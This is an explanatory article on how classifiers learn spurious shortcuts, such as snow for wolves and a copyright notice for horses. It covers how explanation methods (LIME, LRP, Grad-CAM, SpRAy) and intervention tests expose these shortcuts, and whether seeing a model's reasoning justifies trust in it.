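# Finding spurious correlations by looking inside a model, and whether seeing its reasoning justifies trust

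## What a spurious correlation is, and when trust in a model is justified

A machine-learning classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy" to a chest scan, or "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Instead of writing its rules by hand, developers supply many labeled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The developers then measure accuracy on examples they held back from training. Neither step dictates how the model arrives at its answers, so a classifier can score well by detecting something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. For example, a classifier meant to recognize wolves may respond to the snow around them.

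Researchers have built many displays meant to show a model's reasoning. People use them to catch models that are right for the wrong reason and to decide whether a model deserves their trust, but these two uses need different evidence.

### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and artefacts

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) define it more exactly as any correlation between the label and a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. In their running example, a model must sort photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The bird's characteristics are relevant and the background is not, but waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background is correlated with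 the label.

A model that sorts the photographs by background has learned a shortcut, which is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. The correlation is a property of the data, and a model trained on that data does not necessarily come to depend on it.

The link between waterbirds and water exists in nature, but other links arise only from artefacts, which are marks or properties introduced when people collect or process the data. For example, if every waterbird photograph has a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does, the signature predicts the label perfectly in that collection but probably nowhere else.

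The word "spurious" is used in different ways. Statisticians apply it to any correlation that is not causal, even a dependable one. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not change the light, since the phase of the moon explains the correlation, but the correlation is stable and a forecaster could use it. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) object to spurious features because their link to the label tends to change when the data change. For Steinmann and colleagues, whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats rather than birds, the water would be relevant and the bird's plumage would be spurious. Spurious correlations therefore cannot be identified from the data alone, because someone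 has to specify what the model should use.

Models learn shortcuts because training does little to prevent it. Training usually minimises the average error on the training examples, and a label such as "waterbird" doesn't specify what makes a bird a waterbird. If water is easier to detect than the shape of a bill, the model tends to rely on water. According to Steinmann and colleagues, the same can happen when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious one.

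The problem is also called the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and his answers were mostly correct. Von Osten was honest, and a commission that looked for trickery in 1904 found none. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's movements, not doing arithmetic. Hans started tapping when the questioner bent forward very slightly after posing a problem, and stopped when the questioner gave a tiny, involuntary jerk of the head at the right number.

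### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

Developers usually split one collection of examples at random into a training set and a test set. Testing a model on examples it wasn't trained on helps reveal whether it has memorised its training examples. It does little to reveal a shortcut, because a random split leaves the spurious correlation in both sets. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs, a rule that uses only the background will be right about 95% of the time on both sets.

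*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a spurious correlation. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but so would a rule based on shape, on position, or on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing only when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, which revealed that it had learned position. Pictures without that link are "out-of-distribution" data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training set.

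When the correlation is imperfect, however, even a test set from the same source contains some counterexamples, such as the 5% of birds in front of the wrong background, though they barely affect the average. A developer who had labelled the backgrounds could score those photographs separately and detect the shortcut from their very high error rate, but the developer must already suspect the background. If every waterbird photograph carries a signature and no landbird photograph does, the test set has no counterexamples to score.

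An out-of-distribution test has the same weakness, since its designer has to guess which feature to vary. Looking inside a model is appealing largely because it might reveal a cue nobody had thought of.

### Displays of a model's apparent reasoning

The most common display is the heatmap, an overlay that scores how much each pixel or region of an image contributed to one prediction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described a basic version. An image classifier computes a score S for each class, and S is a complicated function of the image I. Close to one particular image, though, a linear function approximates it:

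S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here w is the gradient of the score, which gives the rate at which the score changes as the value of each pixel in each colour channel changes. The heatmap shows the gradient's largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. Deleting a whole object is a large change, so the heatmap doesn't necessarily show how that would affect the score.

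Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled, and later methods modify them:

- *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added.
- Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, so that the pixel scores sum to the difference in output between the two.
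- Grad-CAM, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets it out, uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer and adds them into a coarse map of regions that favour the class.

A heatmap highlights part of an image, but the viewer has to infer why that part matters. If the heatmap is bright over a bird's wing, the model may be using the wing's shape, its colour, or a watermark that happens to lie across it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that its method does not address the interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

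Feature visualization produces a synthetic image that strongly activates a chosen part of the model. The researcher holds the weights fixed, starts from a blank image and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Simonyan and colleagues did this for a class score S(I), searching for the image I that maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where the second term penalises extreme pixel values. The same search works for a single unit in the middle of a network, or for a weighted combination of units, called a direction. Because the result does not depend on any one photograph, it can reveal a cue missing from the images the researcher inspected.

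To compute a score for a named concept such as stripes, an analyst gathers example images, finds the direction in the model's internal activations that separates them from other images, and measures how far a shift in that direction raises the model's score for "zebra". This method can test only concepts that somebody has thought to name. Language models add another kind of display, the written reasoning they generate along with an answer.

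These displays differ widely in how much they depend on the model's internals. Concept scores and visualizations of hidden units depend on activations inside the network, and Grad-CAM depends on those of one layer. Calculating plain gradients or integrated gradients requires access to the weights, but both methods describe how the output responds to the input. Integrated gradients gives identical maps for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal structures differ. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists this property among the method's axioms. Some other heatmap methods need no access to the internals because they hide or alter parts of the input and record what happens to the output. Written reasoning is itself an output, so reading it does not amount to inspecting the model's internals.

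### The intervention test

A display can only suggest that a model relies on a particular cue. To check, the researcher runs an intervention test, adding, removing or altering the cue to see whether the model's output changes.

Pfungst tested Hans both by removing the cue and by supplying it deliberately. To remove it, he fitted the horse with large blinders and ran 102 trials. Hans answered correctly in two of the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 where he could. In the other 11, it was unclear whether he could see. Hans wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort could not explain the failures. To supply the cue, Pfungst asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this type gave similar results. The blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner, and the false totals showed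 that the questioner's movements controlled the tapping even when they led to a wrong answer.

For the bird classifier, the corresponding experiment is to paint out the signature on a waterbird image and paste one onto a landbird image. For text, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a test called erasure. The researcher deletes the words that a heatmap ranks highest, which should change the prediction, or the words it ranks lowest, which should not.

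A careless intervention can mislead. When Hans wore an earlier, smaller set of blinders, Pfungst could not be sure in 39 of 108 trials whether he had peered over the edge, and 72% of the answers in those trials were correct. Von Osten counted such trials as ones without sight, so Hans seemed not to need to see anyone. The opposite problem is fairly common with images. A grey rectangle placed over the signature adds a new object, and the model may be reacting to that. Even when an intervention avoids these problems, its result applies only to the cue that the researcher altered.

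### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a model, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is how much the person actually depends on the model, measured by how often they follow its output. Trust and reliance can change independently. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes psychological confidence from practical dependence.

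Trustworthiness is a property of the model. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tie it to a "contract", a stated requirement for what the model should be able to do, such as classify correctly or avoid discriminating by race. They consider a person's trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. If trust doesn't change, it came from something else, perhaps a polished interface. By this standard, trust in a good model can still be unwarranted, in which case the user is lucky that nothing goes wrong.

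They also point out that trust in a model's correctness depends on more than its overall accuracy. A yes/no classifier might be right only half the time, no better than a coin flip, but be right far more often on some types of case than on others. An explanation that reveals which types these are lets the user know when to follow the classifier. Users therefore need calibrated trust, which is higher where the model is right and lower where it is wrong.

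An invented example shows how much this can differ from trusting the model more. A model answers 100 yes/no cases and gets 80 right. A user sees each answer and either follows it or gives the opposite one, so rejecting a wrong answer produces a right decision.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
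| Total cases followed | 80 | 96 |
| Final decisions that are right | 70 + 10 = 80 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

Reliance has gone up by a fifth, but the decisions are no better because the user accepts eight more right answers and eight more wrong ones. Over-reliance, meaning following the model when it is wrong, has risen from 50% of the model's errors to 90%. The user followed 87.5% of the model's right answers before the explanations and 97.5% afterwards, so the gap between the rates for right and wrong answers has shrunk from 37.5 percentage points to 7.5. The user now barely distinguishes the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and would also score 80 by accepting every answer.

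### From "it shows the expected reasoning" to "trust it"

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output, and plausible if it matches what a person expects good reasoning to look like. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human approval therefore measures plausibility. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might receive a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

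Helping users make better decisions does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would follow the model more often when it was right and do better at their task, even though those words played no special part in the prediction.

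With these distinctions in place, the common argument for trusting a model on the strength of its displays can be set out. The model shows the reasoning a competent person would expect, so people should trust it. The inference needs three premises:

1. The display is faithful.
2. The inspected inputs resemble those the model will meet in use.
3. A model that relied on a shortcut would have produced a different-looking display.

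Faithfulness is hard to confirm because nobody can compare an explanation directly with the process it describes. Researchers use proxies such as erasure instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Written reasoning needs particular care because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues, research on language models' explanations of themselves has favoured plausibility over faithfulness.

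People commonly look at a few examples and generalise, but those examples may not be representative. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, tested such generalisations on a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. In one sentence the word "memorable" received a contribution score of 0.48, which suggests a rule that words at least as positive as "memorable" score 0.48 or more. Across the corpus, the rule held for 3.1% of the words it covered. To make it hold about 90% of the time, the researchers had to widen the score range to between −0.01 and 1, which tells a user very little. The natural guess that the model ignores words such as "for" held more often, but still failed for more than a third of them.

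The premise about shortcut models is the easiest to overlook, and Bayes' rule shows how much hangs on it. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an observer starts out 80% confident that a model is sound, with a 20% chance that it relies on a shortcut, and suppose a sound model produces a display that looks right 90% of the time. The display looks right. If shortcut models also look right 80% of the time, the probability that this one is sound becomes

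(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.72 / 0.88 ≈ 82%.

The observer has learned almost nothing. If shortcut models look right only 20% of the time, the denominator falls to 0.76 and the probability rises to about 95%. The observer sees the same picture in both cases. Only the rate at which shortcut models look normal differs, and nobody can find that rate by studying one model's display. To measure it, researchers have to build models with known shortcuts and examine their displays. A blind test of this type found that such models can look normal.

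With the same numbers, a display that looks wrong lowers confidence in the model from 80% to about 67% if shortcut models usually look normal, and to about 33% if they seldom do. Even the larger drop leaves a one-in-three chance that the model is sound, so an odd-looking heatmap is a reason to run an intervention test on the cue it points to, but it is a poor substitute for that test.

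## The wolf classifier that detected snow

In an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a wolf classifier that detected snow. They asked people, before and after showing them explanations of its predictions, whether they trusted it. The aim was to test whether explanations help people notice a shortcut and then trust the model less. The explanations came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which the same paper introduced.

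### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME explains one prediction at a time by hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes. For an image, the steps are:

1. Divide the image into regions of similar, adjoining pixels, known as superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the image and grey out a random subset of the regions in each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class of interest.
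4. Fit a linear model that predicts those probabilities from which regions are visible, counting copies that resemble the original more heavily.
5. Highlight the regions with the largest positive weights in the linear model.

LIME never looks inside the classifier. It needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier.

Formally, the explanation of an input x is the linear model g that minimises

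L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for an altered copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which regions of that copy are visible. The loss L is the sum of g's squared errors over all the copies, each multiplied by a proximity weight, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). This weight shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, at a rate set by σ. The term Ω(g) keeps the explanation short. It is zero if g uses at most K regions and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so LIME first picks K regions with Lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

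As an invented example, take a photograph of a husky with three regions: the snow, the dog and the trees. The classifier wrongly calls it a wolf, with a probability of 0.90. LIME collects these results:

| Visible regions | Probability of "wolf" | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, dog, trees | 0.90 | 1 |
| Snow, dog | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Snow, trees | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Dog, trees | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Snow | 0.80 | 0.25 |
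| Dog | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Trees | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If the explanation may use all three regions, one linear model fits every row exactly:

g = 0.05 + 0.75 · snow + 0.10 · dog + 0 · trees

If K is 1, LIME keeps only the snow. The best fit then comes from two weighted averages, about 0.87 for rows where the snow is visible and 0.125 for rows where it is hidden. This gives g ≈ 0.13 + 0.74 · snow. This shorter explanation is slightly less accurate because it predicts 0.87 for the original photograph instead of 0.90.

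Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to book and DVD reviews, with classifiers simple enough to read directly. Each classifier used at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. The researchers also acknowledge that LIME cannot handle some cases. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", hiding regions will not reveal why, because the tone covers the whole picture.

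van Busschbach (2023), in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, a bachelor's thesis, found another gap after rebuilding a husky/wolf classifier on raw pixel values. LIME highlighted snow in the two photographs that the classifier labelled "wolf", one of which showed a husky. For a husky without snow, every region received a weight of zero. Greying out regions can remove snow but never add it, so the classifier answered "husky" for every altered copy. Someone who inspected only "husky" predictions would have learned nothing about the shortcut. The highlighted regions also shifted somewhat with the random seed, the number of copies and the colour used to hide regions, although the snow remained recognisable.

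### The experiment with 27 participants

Ribeiro and colleagues trained their classifier on 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, and it used features from an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

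The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, though in the first version of the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues describe them as graduate students and professors. Each participant first saw ten predictions without explanations, eight of which were correct. In the other two, the classifier labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf.

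The participants then said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Next they saw the same ten images with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each person had named snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the model might be using.

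| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

### What the result supports

The rise in the number of people naming snow is too large to attribute to chance. Only two people didn't name it afterwards, so at most two had stopped naming it, in which case fifteen had started. If people were equally likely to change their answers in either direction, a split that uneven would occur about twice in a thousand times.

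The fall in trust is less certain because the paper gives only totals, not how each person changed. If seven people lost trust and nobody gained it, the same calculation gives a probability of about 1.6%. If ten lost it and three gained it, which would produce the same totals, the probability is about 9%.

It is also unclear how much of either change came from the explanations. Each participant answered the same questions about the same images twice. Some may have noticed the snow just because they looked at the two mistakes again, and others may have assumed that a repeated question called for a new answer. The experiment had no separate group that saw the images twice without explanations, which would have shown how large these effects were.

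The shortcut was also unusually easy to spot. Snow is bright, covers a large area and has a familiar name, and both mistakes pointed to it. Nearly half the participants had thought of it before they saw any explanation. People would find a slight difference in image sharpness much harder to recognise, even if the explanation highlighted the right pixels.

A bigger problem for any claim about trust is that participants saw only a bad model. Trust in it dropped from 10 to 3, but trust in a good wolf classifier might have dropped just as far if seeing explanations makes people suspicious of any classifier. The explanations would then have made people warier without making them better judges. The experiment therefore shows that trust in a bad model can fall once an explanation exposes its shortcut, but not that people can tell bad models from good ones. Showing that requires a test comparing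 both kinds.

Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues did include a comparison, between two classifiers that labeled text as being about Christianity or atheism. The first was trained on raw newsgroup posts and relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The second was trained on a version of the posts with many such words removed. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from other sources (57.3% against 69.0%).

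Workers recruited online, 100 in each condition, compared explanations from both classifiers on up to six documents and chose the one they expected to perform better in the real world. They were good at picking the better classifier with every explanation method, and did best with LIME. This is stronger evidence that explanations can help people choose between models, but the workers had to pick one of the two, and a person can do that correctly without knowing whether either classifier deserves trust. Every condition included explanations, so the experiment also does not measure how well people would have chosen from the documents and predictions alone.

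### Testing whether people can predict the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, studied huskies and wolves again, using separate groups of people. They tested whether people could predict a model's answers, a more objective measure than asking whether they trusted it. Someone who has worked out the snow rule should expect the model to call a husky in snow a wolf.

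The study had 1,150 online participants across three tasks, and about 240 people per task passed the screening, including 242 for huskies and wolves. Each person saw one of six types of heatmap (LIME was not among them), no explanation, or a control heatmap that did not depend on the model. Participants studied five images with the model's answers and any heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice with fresh images. The score, called utility, is the accuracy of people who trained with a given heatmap divided by the accuracy of those who trained without one, so a utility above 1 means the heatmap helped.

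The husky/wolf model again relied on the background. In the second task, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. The third task used a standard image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the wolves and foxes, the researchers chose images so that the model was wrong half the time, so a participant who simply named the animal would score 50%.

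| Heatmap | Husky/wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no explanation. On the husky/wolf task, people predicted the model's answers about 62% of the time on average after training without heatmaps, and about 82% after training with Grad-CAM. The control heatmap did not help, so the gain did not come just from having an extra picture. This result supports the 2016 finding that explanations can reveal reliance on snow, and it avoids the 2016 study's problem of repeated questions.

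The best heatmap depended on the task. Plain gradients were among the least useful for wolves but among the most useful for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that gradient maps break up a broad cue, such as a background, into scattered specks, but suit fine details, such as the veins or edge of a leaf. Grad-CAM highlights coarse regions, which suit broad cues better than fine details.

No heatmap helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues tested whether standard measures of faithfulness, which apply the erasure test to pixels, could explain this, but those measures did not predict which heatmaps helped people. The visual complexity of the heatmaps did not explain the failure on foxes either. The researchers favor the explanation that a heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was, which helps little when the ears are highlighted for both species. In support,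 the highlighted regions of the two classes scored as more alike on an automated measure of visual similarity for foxes than for wolves or for most of the leaf heatmaps. This remains a hypothesis because the study included only three tasks.

Utility measures understanding rather than trust, and a person could predict a model well and still rely on it too much. The fox result still matters for calibrated trust because heatmaps did not help people anticipate a standard classifier's ordinary mistakes, which no planted cue had caused.

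The encouraging result on wolves also varies with the set-up. *CRAFT* (2022) introduced a method of the same name that groups image patches by the activations they produce inside the network and presents each group as a concept. In the paper's own test on the wolf task, CRAFT achieved a utility of 1.53, higher than all six heatmap methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that 32 people saw CRAFT's explanations. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran a version of the task with 161 people, and CRAFT scored only 0.89, while the method introduced in that paper scored 1.25.

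The second test was not an exact repeat. Geng and colleagues used an adapted set of images, gave participants more training examples and showed every method's explanations as boxes. Without explanations, their participants averaged 68%, compared with 62% in the first test, which left less room for improvement. Still, the same method went from the best result on the task to a worse result than no explanation, and in both papers the researchers' own method scored highest. On the foxes, neither method did better than no explanation. CRAFT scored 0.87 in its own paper, and VisionLogic scored 0.98.

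## The horse classifier that read a copyright notice

The horse classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) picked up its shortcut by accident, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately taught their wolf classifier to detect snow. The horse classifier learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that computer-vision researchers had used for years. About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets came from one horse-themed website and had its copyright notice near the bottom edge. The classifier used the notice to recognise horses, and the benchmark could not reveal this because test photographs had the notice too.

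The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that describes small patches of an image numerically, compares them with 256 typical patterns and passes a summary to a linear classifier. The researchers compared it with a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and then on PASCAL photographs. The two were almost equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which measures how reliably a model ranks horse photographs above the rest, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector model and 81.6% for the network. But the network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's were brightest on the lower left corner.

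### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share. Suppose unit j in one layer has relevance R_j. LRP divides that amount among the units feeding into j, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j, where z_ij = a_i · w_ij

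Here a_i is the activation of unit i, and w_ij is the weight on its connection to unit j. The sum over j collects the shares that unit i receives from all the units above it. Nothing is lost or added along the way, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. This is the conservation property, and it means that the pixel scores add up to the model's output:

Σ_p R_p = f(x)

Take an invented network with two inputs, a copyright notice with the value 2 and a horse with the value 1. They feed two hidden units, A and B, which feed the horse score:

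- A = 3 · 2 + 2 · 1 = 8
- B = 1 · 2 + 2 · 1 = 4
- Horse score = 1 · A + 0.5 · B = 8 + 2 = 10

Going backwards, A gets a relevance of 8 and B gets 2, because those were their contributions to the score. The notice supplied 6 of A's 8 and 2 of B's 4, so its relevance is (6/8) · 8 + (2/4) · 2 = 7. The horse's relevance is (2/8) · 8 + (2/4) · 2 = 3, and the two add up to 10.

A plain gradient map of the same network would show the notice and the horse about equally bright, because the score rises at a rate of 3.5 as the notice's value increases and at a rate of 3 as the horse's does. LRP gives a different result because it divides up the score the model produced.

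In this toy network, deleting the notice lowers the score by exactly 7. Real networks contain units that switch off and contributions that cancel out, so a relevance score predicts the effect of a deletion less reliably. Researchers also adapt the rule to the type of layer. One version counts only positive contributions, and another adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the shares stable when contributions nearly cancel. For the Fisher vector model, the last step spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so its heatmaps are coarser than the neural network's.

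### Removing the notice and pasting it elsewhere

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the intervention test by both removing and adding the notice. When they edited it out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse. The bright area in the corner of the heatmap disappeared and the rest stayed the same. The same edit barely affected the neural network. They also pasted the notice onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model had correctly rejected the original picture as a horse, but it classified the edited one as a horse.

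Besides editing individual pictures, the researchers compared horse photographs with and without the notice across the whole test set. The Fisher vector model recognised a considerably larger share of those with the notice, while the notice made little difference to the network's results. The network serves as a control, because if photographs from that website were simply easier, it should have done better on them too.

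A similar comparison for jumping hurdles gave a misleading result. Both models recognised horses more often when the picture contained hurdles, which suggests that both relied on the hurdles. But the heatmaps highlighted hurdles only for the Fisher vector model. For the network, they highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, and the researchers concluded that it was responding to how a horse looks from the front in mid-jump. They based this conclusion on the heatmaps, not on tests with the hurdles edited out.

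The researchers attribute the Fisher vector model's shortcuts partly to its design. The model summarises eight areas of each image separately (the whole image, three strips and four quarters), so a mark that always sits near the bottom consistently affects the same part of the summary. PASCAL is also small and not very varied. The network had already learned from ImageNet, which has categories for zebras and sorrel horses, so it needed to learn less from PASCAL.

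### Sorting heatmaps automatically

Researchers first found the copyright notice by looking at heatmaps one at a time. To speed up the search, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of every image. It has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every photograph in a category.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells, adding up the relevance within each cell.
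3. Link each heatmap to the few others it most resembles, and look for groups with many links inside them and few links between them.
4. Inspect the groups that stand apart, starting with the categories where the separation is clearest.

The third step uses spectral clustering. Let W be a table with a 1 for every pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a table with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The analyst computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap. For example, eigenvalues of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40 would suggest four groups. The researchers used a rescaled version of L to compare categories of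 different sizes.

For horses, the Fisher vector model's heatmaps fell into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, and two highlighted the copyright notice, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. When the researchers clustered the photographs instead of the heatmaps, they found only one main group, so clustering the data without the model would not have exposed the notice.

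SpRAy found a new shortcut in the neural network, the model that had passed the horse test. The network accepts only square images, so its developers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue bands, and one group of aeroplane heatmaps was bright on those bands. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the shortcut. The network's sensible heatmaps for horses had therefore been a poor guide to how it recognised aeroplanes.

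SpRAy saves a person from studying hundreds or thousands of heatmaps, but it only groups them. Someone still has to recognise what the bright areas in a group have in common, decide whether that is relevant to the task, and run an intervention test.

### Artefacts in ImageNet

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 categories by eye, but ImageNet's standard benchmark has 1,000. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) added a separability score, which is high when the groups in a category are compact and far apart, and used it to rank the categories. With this extended version of SpRAy, they examined VGG-16, a widely used image network, and found these candidates:

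| Category | Suspected artefact |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | Watermark in the lower left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, and a watermark at the bottom right |
| Stole | Mannequin heads |
| Mountain bike | Grey border with a watermark |
| Laptop | The same computer-drawn lid, with different patterns printed on it |
| Jigsaw puzzle | The outline of the cut pieces |
| Swimming trunks | Men's bare upper bodies |

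To check the ranking, the researchers looked for artefacts in the 20 categories with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a strong indicator of artefacts, although the researchers themselves judged what counted as one. A low score did not guarantee that a category had none. High scores also needed interpretation. For swimming trunks, the two most distinctive groups contained good examples of trunks, and the group of upper bodies came third out of 32.

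### Shortcuts that clustering misses

One objection to SpRAy is that it finds only artefacts that make some heatmaps look different from others. If every horse photograph had carried the notice in the same corner, all the heatmaps would have had the same bright patch and formed one unremarkable group. Colour artefacts are also hard to detect, because most heatmaps merge the red, green and blue channels into one score per pixel.

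Anders and colleagues tested this weakness with handwritten digits. They made ten versions of the dataset, one for each digit, and in each version coloured about 20% of that digit's images. They trained one network on each version, then coloured every test image to see which networks relied on the colour. They kept the colour channels separate in the heatmaps, which should have made the shortcut easier to find.

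For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, colouring the test images reduced accuracy to below 30%, and SpRAy separated the coloured training images from the plain ones. The network also often mistook other coloured digits for 8s, but SpRAy did not reveal this problem. For 1, the heatmaps separated well even though colour misled the network comparatively little. SpRAy exposed most of the strong colour shortcuts but missed one, in a test where the researchers knew what to look for. Invisible artefacts are harder to identify, because a person may not recognise them even when the clustering works.

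Clustering the relevance of units inside the network, instead of pixels, can help find artefacts that vary in position or appearance. The swimming-trunks group separated best at an intermediate layer, while the grey border and laptop lid groups separated best at the pixel level. Analysts can therefore look in more places, but the method still requires the artefact to set some images apart from the rest.

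A simpler method that ignores relevance did much worse in another test. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in an image collection and searched the network's activations for outliers. The search did little better than chance at finding the altered pictures. When they put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled those as aeroplanes, the search found them almost perfectly. In the first case, every altered picture still showed a real aeroplane, so the patch alone did not make a picture an outlier.

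### Correcting a shortcut once found

A developer who has found an artefact can delete the affected photographs and retrain, but this also discards good pictures of horses. Anders and colleagues propose two alternatives. The first, augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC), adds the artefact to images from other categories and continues training, so that the artefact no longer predicts the label. In the digit experiment, some networks had fallen to about 10% accuracy when every test image was coloured. After this extra training, all of them scored close to their usual 99%.

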